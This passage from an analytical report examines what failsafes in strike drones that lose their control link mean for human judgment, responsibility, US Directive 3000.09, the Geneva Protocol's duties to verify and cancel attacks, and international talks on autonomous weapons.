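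A crew may store an area search as the failsafe and still expect the operator to choose the target. Whether that expectation is realistic depends on how often the link fails first. Suppose, for illustration, that it fails before any lock on 60 of 100 flights, that each of those drones then finds and attacks something, and that 30 percent of the candidates are civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example. Software then chooses the target on most flights, so it would be misleading to call the search a backup, and the 100 launches lead to 18 attacks on civilian vehicles. If the link fails that early on only 5 flights, under the same assumptions, there are one or two such attacks.

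When a crew launches a drone with a stored instruction to attack if the link fails, they intend that attack conditionally, in the way that a person who sets a trap intends to catch whatever walks into it. Ethicists have long distinguished between intending an effect and only foreseeing it, as a doctor foresees the side effects of a drug. The crew does more than foresee the attack, because it isn't a side effect of something else they are doing.

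A commander should ask whether they would send a drone with no link at all to carry out the same fallback in the same place. If they would refuse to let software search a road alone, they shouldn't store that search as the response to a link failure they expect. The question is less urgent when the risk of jamming is low. But crews learn from each flight, and after losing the link a few times over the same road, they have reason to expect another loss there.

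The same reasoning applies to milder responses. A crew that programs a drone to return if it loses the link, then sends it into known jamming, accepts that the attack will probably fail. If they lock the drone onto a target instead, they accept that they probably won't be able to abort. An operator who knows this should confirm the target before locking onto it, even if that means losing some targets.

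### Judgment, control and command

The main public disagreement is about whether people need to retain "judgment" or "control". US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials object to the phrase "meaningful human control" because, as Horowitz explains, it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones. He would also drop the phrase "in the loop" because it suggests that somebody is watching all the time. In his view, a person exercises judgment by authorising the attack and launching the weapon, and remains accountable for what follows.

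Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons, prefers the word "control" to "judgment". In its review of the 2023 US policy, it argues that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, and complains that the policy never explains what level of judgment is "appropriate". In a statement to the UN expert group on these weapons, Human Rights Watch (2025) conceded that absolute control isn't necessary, but said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". The value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it, and limits set in advance become less effective the earlier they are set. The arrival calculation supports the second point. By January 2026 the negotiators had deleted from the group's draft a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable,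 traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked them to restore it.

The ICRC accepts that people judge an autonomous weapon's strikes in advance, because by definition nobody intervenes after activation. It says the user must therefore consider every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, taking into account foreseeable changes and enemy countermeasures. This is possible only if the user tightly limits the targets, area and duration. ICRC (2026) adds that people should be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, or that it should destroy or neutralise itself where necessary. Jamming prevents people from intervening, but limits on area and duration, and a self-destruct timer, can still work without a link.

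The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those whose sensors trigger an attack on anything that fits a general target profile. A drone that loses its link and searches an area for targets meets this definition. A drone that flies on to a preset point doesn't, because a person chose the target, even if they chose it five hours earlier. The ordinary laws of war still apply to that flight.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two kinds of human control. People exercise "control by design" before an attack, by testing the weapon and limiting what it can do. "Finger on the button" control is the power to step in during the attack. Losing the link ends only the second kind, so the operator's ability to abort doesn't excuse poor testing. Firlej and Taeihagh also quote a US delegation's argument that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends has control but exercises hardly any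 judgment. A working link is therefore not proof that the operator is using judgment.

A third group prefers the term "command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" assumes simple machines and constant supervision. Their model is mission command, a tradition dating back to the Prussian army, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the details. The comparison fails when the link is lost, because a drone following a lock can't judge whether its commander would still want the attack. A soldier who has lost radio contact can see a family arrive and conclude that the commander wouldn't. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

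The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both disputed words. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people can exercise judgment before they deploy a weapon, but argues that some minimum of human agency must remain in the attack itself. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter position that earlier human input can't substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

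Pavlov and Hunder report Ukraine's position that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. The Russian developers of the Tyuvik drone have said much the same. These statements are plausible when a drone follows a target lock, and they can be true when it flies to a preset point, although in that case the person decided to hit a place. When a drone searches an area after losing its link, they are true only if "deciding to strike" includes launching a drone that will choose its own target. Horowitz uses "judgment" in close to that sense, but it is probably not what most people understand when an official promises that a human decides.

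The parties disagree less about target lock than their wording suggests. Horowitz would accept it, Ukraine uses it, and the ICRC doesn't consider it autonomous. Under Human Rights Watch's test, the result would depend on how long before impact the operator lost the ability to abort the strike. The serious disagreement is over drones that choose a target after the link has failed.

### When the enemy's jamming leads to the harm

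Suppose a jammer beside the truck cuts the drone's link, and the drone continues toward its locked target and kills somebody who has just walked over from the farmhouse. The crew can truthfully say that they would have aborted if the enemy hadn't jammed them. The jamming was a cause of the death, but so was the drone's stored response to losing the link, since a drone set to break off would probably have turned away.

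States have affirmed that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites this principle and notes that military systems may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. The principle doesn't specify which human is responsible, and people disagree about that.

Devitt's conditions help to separate the responsibility of the soldier who runs the jammer from that of the drone's crew. The soldier is trying to protect the truck and usually doesn't know whether the drone will fall, fly home or carry on. The crew knows, or should know, what its failsafe does, and jamming is one of the first things it has to expect. Human Rights Watch notes that even the US policy lists jamming among the possible causes of failure in such weapons. The side that launched the drone could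 foresee more and chose the response, so it bears most of the responsibility for what the drone does after an ordinary loss of signal.

Horowitz's example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, strengthens this conclusion, though he uses it to defend autonomous weapons. When too many threats arrive at once, the gun's operator can switch it to an automatic mode, and Horowitz counts that switch as a human judgment made on the spot. When a strike drone's failsafe is an area search, enemy jamming triggers the search at a time and place the crew didn't choose. The crew's last judgment was to launch with that response stored, or to keep flying while they still had a link.

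Blame shifts if the enemy does more than break the link. An enemy who transmits false satellite signals to steer a drone into a town, as Ukraine alleges Russia did in Latvia, is choosing where it comes down and bears most of the blame. The crew may still share it if they knew that false signals were common there and relied on satellite navigation anyway. Similarly, an enemy who jams a drone over a civilian road because they know it attacks the nearest vehicle after link loss would be using the failsafe as a weapon.

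On the launching side, the operator shouldn't automatically take the blame for being the last person to touch the controls. Devitt warns that people with little real influence over a complex system can end up being held responsible for its failures. A technician who changed the drone's lost-link response without telling the operator, or a maker who described it wrongly, bears more of the responsibility. The operator is responsible if he knew how the drone would respond and locked it onto a target he hadn't properly identified.

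Investigating a bad strike takes evidence, and a one-way attack drone destroys most of the evidence it carries when it explodes. Devitt's directive would require the system to record what it did and what it sensed, but a recording stored on board rarely survives. The crew's equipment on the ground can still save the settings at launch, the time of the last signal and the last picture. Without those records, a crew could blame a jammer for almost any bad strike, and an investigator would struggle to prove them wrong.

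## What military policy and the laws of war require after link loss

Until 2023, US military policy included a rule about which targets an armed drone could attack after losing its control link. The Pentagon then removed the rule, but other parts of the policy still have much of the same effect. Such a policy binds American forces as an order from their superiors, who can change it or grant exceptions. The treaties on the laws of war bind every state that has joined them, but they have no article on control links, so lawyers have to apply more general duties. New international rules for autonomous weapons are still only proposals.

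### The American policy of 2012

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that select their own targets. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

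Paragraph 4.c.(1) required designers to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform didn't select and engage a target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. In the truck example, where the link is assumed to fail 740 m and 26 s before impact, the drone could have followed its lock to the truck under this rule, but it couldn't have selected another target.

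The Pentagon could still have approved a drone that searched for new targets after link loss, but only with a decision by senior officials. The sentence on link loss was part of a list of weapons that could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. Any weapon outside the list needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before troops received it for operational use. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior review but not the legal review.

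### What the 2023 version still requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains no such sentence. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only in the glossary, among the possible causes of a weapon's "failure". The Pentagon presented the revision as modest. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article from the department's news service, Garamone (2023) writes that the core of the directive hadn't changed. Breaking Defense likewise found no major new limits in the text, which had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart for programme officials.

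How the policy treats link loss now depends mainly on its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone whose operator normally locks each target, but which starts an area search if the link fails, has such a mode, so it needs the review even if its link never fails. It would have needed one under the 2012 version too, so the missing sentence makes less practical difference than it might seem.

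The old wording was easier to apply because a tester could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked a target its operator hadn't selected. Under the new wording, someone first has to recognise that a failsafe counts as a mode of operation. A maker who calls the failsafe "lock recovery" may believe, sincerely or because it is convenient, that the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single object. A type of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as a group. In the earlier case, three identical trucks pass behind trees after link loss. If the operator selected the whole convoy, a drone that attacks a different truck in it is still attacking a target he selected. If he marked only the second truck, the software has selected a new target. The same drone and software can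 therefore fall within the definition on one attack and outside it on the next, depending on what the operator selected.

The definition of semi-autonomous weapons also covers homing munitions that find their target after launch. Users must plan the attack to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A drone sent to a launcher in an empty field could qualify, even if it has to find the launcher by itself. The requirement is harder to meet on a busy road. The search example assumed 200 vehicles in a 2 by 2 km square. If they were spread evenly, a circle with a radius of 300 m would contain about 14 of them. The directive sets no numerical limit on the chance that a wrong vehicle is in view.

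The classifications below are inferences from these definitions.

| Stored response | Probable classification under the 2023 directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hover, return, land or self-destruct | No change | The drone doesn't engage a target |
| Hold heading | No autonomous mode | The software doesn't select anything |
| Hold course to a lock | Semi-autonomous | The operator selected the object |
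| Attack the best match after losing a lock | Autonomous if the match may be outside what the operator selected | The software may select a new target |
| Fly to a preset point | Semi-autonomous | A person selected what to hit there |
| Area search for a type of vehicle | Autonomous | A type isn't a specific target group |
| Search, then ask; silence means no | Semi-autonomous | The operator approves each target |
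| Search, then ask; silence means yes | Autonomous | The drone can attack without an answer |

The simplest FPV drones may fall outside the directive, because it exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives wire-guided ones as an example. A pilot who steers a drone into a truck over an optical fibre is guiding it in a very similar way. Adding software that follows a locked target would probably bring the drone under the directive.

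### Time limits, and changes made in the field

The Department of Defense also requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version of the policy had a similar requirement for time but didn't mention area.

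A drone without a link can't get further input, so it has to stop the attack once it reaches either limit. The drone sent to find a convoy between six and seven, for example, must stop searching at seven if its link has failed, but link loss alone doesn't require it to stop before then. The operator's silence doesn't count as input, so the drone's designer can't treat it as permission to continue. How much protection this requirement gives depends on how tight the limits are.

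The directive's glossary describes reducing the risk of failure as bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. A designer therefore can't cite the directive as requiring every drone to turn back when the enemy jams it.

Pentagon policy restricts what units may change. Senior commanders must make sure that any use or modification that takes a weapon outside the exemptions from senior review has specific approval. If a technician switches on an area search in a drone that the Pentagon approved for operator-selected targets, the unit needs that approval before flying it. A drone that has already passed a senior review needs another if its software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough that the old approval no longer covers it. New pictures of trucks in zebra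 paint probably wouldn't require a review, but adding fuel tankers to the target list might. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the separate legal review is still required.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created in 2012. When the organisation's representatives and others asked about the review at a January 2023 briefing, a Pentagon official wouldn't comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or the Pentagon kept the reviews secret.

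The Pentagon also has responsible-AI principles, which come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials from four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is how the Pentagon would find out that a failsafe it expected to be rare had become routine.

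### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defense secretary, 90 days (until 3 September) to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, followed by a review every year.

As of early December, no updated directive with new wording on lost communications appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to buy and use far more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that should start operating by 1 October 2027, but doesn't mention a revised directive.

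The memorandum doesn't mention link loss, and its general requirements can conflict. It calls for AI that is both "robust" and "controllable". A robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions, so a drone that finishes its attack under jamming counts as robust. People can monitor a controllable system and correct it as needed, but a jammed drone can't receive a correction. A drone that returns home when the link fails isn't being corrected either, but it leaves the next decision to a person. The update will have to address this conflict to help a designer choose a failsafe.

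The memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. That makes it more important for a commander to know which failsafe the drone has.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, not only the drone that delivers the explosive. That could matter if software on the ground chooses a vehicle, sends its description to the drone and then loses contact. The present definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires an operator to have selected the vehicle. For link loss, the simplest improvement would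 be to restore the 2012 sentence and apply it to every strike drone that hasn't passed a senior review.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Military doctrine explains how forces should plan and fight, but has less authority than a directive about which weapons the Pentagon may develop. The American doctrine on choosing targets changed in April 2026 without a public announcement, and Bloomberg News reviewed a copy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI does, "with human monitoring". Fast-moving wars and enemy advances may require completely autonomous systems, according to the chapter.

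If software starts an attack and the control and video links then fail, no person has started the attack or can monitor it. The published excerpts don't cover this case. They acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document doesn't supply.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That can be true of current practice even though the new chapter describes something different for the future. The chapter doesn't authorize fielding a drone that searches after link loss. Such a drone would still have to go through the directive's review, unless someone waived the review or the coming update changed it.

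### The duty to verify and to cancel

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds the states that have ratified it, including Ukraine and Russia. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It does accept that many of the protocol's duties bind it as customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they consider them legally required.

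Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

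Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A civilian walking up to an army truck doesn't automatically trigger this duty, because destroying a truck full of ammunition may justify some risk to one passer-by, though destroying an empty one may not. If the truck turns out to be an ambulance, the drone's crew has to stop the attack.

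What "becomes apparent" after link loss depends on which connections still work. If the video link survives, the operator may see a red cross on the truck's roof but be unable to send an abort, so he wouldn't be breaking the duty at that moment. If both links have failed, he may not learn about the red cross until another drone films the wreck. In either case, lawyers would have to look at the earlier decisions to lock the truck and to store that failsafe.

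Choosing a drone's failsafe is part of choosing the weapons and methods of an attack. Suppose the link rarely fails on the route to a depot, so a drone that breaks off after link loss would destroy the depot almost as reliably as one that continues. If the continuing drone puts more civilians at risk, the planner should choose the one that breaks off. On a heavily jammed route, a drone that always breaks off may have almost no chance of success. The planner then has a stronger military reason to use a drone that continues to a locked target or preset point, but also has to expect that nobody will be able to abort the strike.

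The estimate of expected civilian harm has to include the risk that link loss will prevent the operator from aborting. Suppose that the link fails on 60 of 100 flights, that civilians arrive near the target once every ten minutes on average and stay for five, and that an operator with a link would always see them and abort. If the link is lost 26 s before impact, about 2 of the 100 attacks take place with a newly arrived civilian present. If it is lost 30 minutes before, about 24 do. A planner who assumes that the operator can always abort would leave all of these attacks out of the estimate.

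Verification is difficult to apply to an area search because it is unclear when the attack begins. If launching the drone is the attack, the planner can verify the kind of traffic on the road and the software's error rate. If each dive at a vehicle is a separate attack, only the software checks that particular vehicle. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits the dive better than the launch, but people can carry out verification only before the launch.

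### May a commander use a weapon that probably can't be recalled?

On a permissive reading, the laws of war allow a strike drone to complete an attack after it loses its control link. Artillery shells and many missiles can't be recalled either, and the law has never banned them for that reason. Customary law, as worded in the Red Cross's study, requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. On this reading, it requires nothing more once cancelling is impossible. The commander must verify the target and weigh the expected harm before the last point at which a person can act. If both checks support the attack, losing the link later doesn't make it unlawful.

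A stricter reading relies on another part of Article 57, the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout a military operation. On this view, a commander can't give up the ability to cancel an attack and then use that inability as an excuse. Before launch, he must consider whether he could feasibly keep that ability, for instance with a fibre-optic drone, a relay or a different failsafe. If he can't keep it, he may use the weapon only where the last information about the target will probably still be true at impact. The views of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch on control, described earlier, are closer to this reading.

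The permissive reading is right that the text doesn't support a general ban on weapons that can't be recalled. But under that reading, a crew expecting heavy jamming could seem to have fewer duties than a crew expecting a good link. The stricter reading avoids this problem by applying the law to the choice of failsafe as well as the final minute. Its drawback is that an enemy could make a truck harder to attack lawfully by jamming the area around it. The truck still wouldn't be immune, because the commander could use a weapon whose operator verified the target shortly before impact.

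For a lock set 26 s before impact (assumed), both readings will usually lead to the same result, because the operator has just seen the truck and little can change before it is hit. A strike on a preset point could also be lawful under either reading if the target is a bridge or an ammunition bunker that people rarely go near. The readings differ when the target is a warehouse that civilians may enter during a half-hour flight. The permissive reading allows the strike if the planner reasonably expects that the harm won't be excessive. The stricter one also requires the planner to explain why it wasn't feasible to use a weapon that someone could recall.

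An area search after link loss is hard to justify under either reading if the area has much civilian traffic. Article 51 of the protocol prohibits attacks with a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military objective. In the earlier example, where 10 of 200 vehicles were military, about 30 percent of the candidates were civilian. No treaty sets a permitted error rate, but a commander who knows that figure would struggle to argue that he had done everything feasible to verify the targets. A search for large radar vehicles in an area without civilian traffic would be much easier to defend.

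### Reviewing the failsafe as part of the weapon

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself, without approval from any international body, and doesn't have to publish the result.

Lawyers generally assess a weapon in its normal, expected use, which includes link loss for a drone that will fly mostly against targets protected by jamming. A review that covers only what the drone does with a working link would miss much of what it does at the front. Reviewers would need to know how long the drone may look for a lost target, the minimum score it accepts as a match, and how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Makers seldom publish these figures, but a state that buys thousands of drones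 can demand them.

A software update can change a drone enough to require a new legal review. Lawyers might approve a drone that, after losing its link, follows a target if it has already locked onto one and otherwise returns. If an update then makes it search for vehicles instead of returning, the airframe and warhead are the same, but the drone now chooses targets, which is reason enough to treat it as a new method of warfare. Ukrainian and Russian units change their drones constantly, often in small workshops, and a full review for every new antenna would be pointless. A more practical rule would require legal approval for changes to certain settings, which should include the longest permitted search and the response to link loss.

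The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but its policy goes further by requiring a legal review both when the Department of Defense acquires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon and when it modifies one.

### What Ukraine and Russia have stated

The Ukrainian defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on a target. Taken literally, this rules out letting a drone search an area and attack without an operator. The 2012 American sentence ruled out roughly the same thing.

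A policy statement on a ministry website is not an order to crews about which failsafe to store. The Azov officer's account covers only his own unit. The Russian developers of the Tyuvik say that an operator determines the target, but their assurance covers only that product, not the V2U. The duties in Articles 36 and 57 bind both countries regardless of what their ministries or manufacturers say.

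### The talks in Geneva and the Red Cross's proposals

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also sets self-destruction standards for scattered mines. The expert group in those discussions uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which doesn't settle whether control must last until impact or whether a decision at launch is enough.

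In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to decide the next step on autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that they agreed to work on proposals for two more years, which may be binding or voluntary. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but the talks need every country's agreement, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The meeting therefore produced no new law, including on link loss.

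Before the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called on states to draft binding rules within a year. According to Mother Jones, it wants the rules to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives. The ICRC's proposals, which date back to 2021, would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale, and only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

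The ICRC doesn't count a drone that follows an operator's lock as autonomous, so these limits wouldn't apply to it. Under the limits, a drone that searches for soldiers after link loss would be illegal. Civilian traffic would also make it illegal for a drone to search for trucks on a road, even if its software were very good. An autonomous drone couldn't attack an ordinary lorry at all, even one that an army has borrowed to carry shells, because the lorry is a military objective only through its use. The drone could attack an air-defence launcher alone in a field.

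The requirement for supervision is hard to meet once the link has failed. A designer who closely followed the ICRC's advice on self-destruction and self-neutralisation would let the drone search only while somebody could still intervene, and would have it disable its warhead soon after link loss. Such a drone would often fail to attack under jamming, which helps explain why states that are fighting or preparing for a drone war have been reluctant to make these limits binding.
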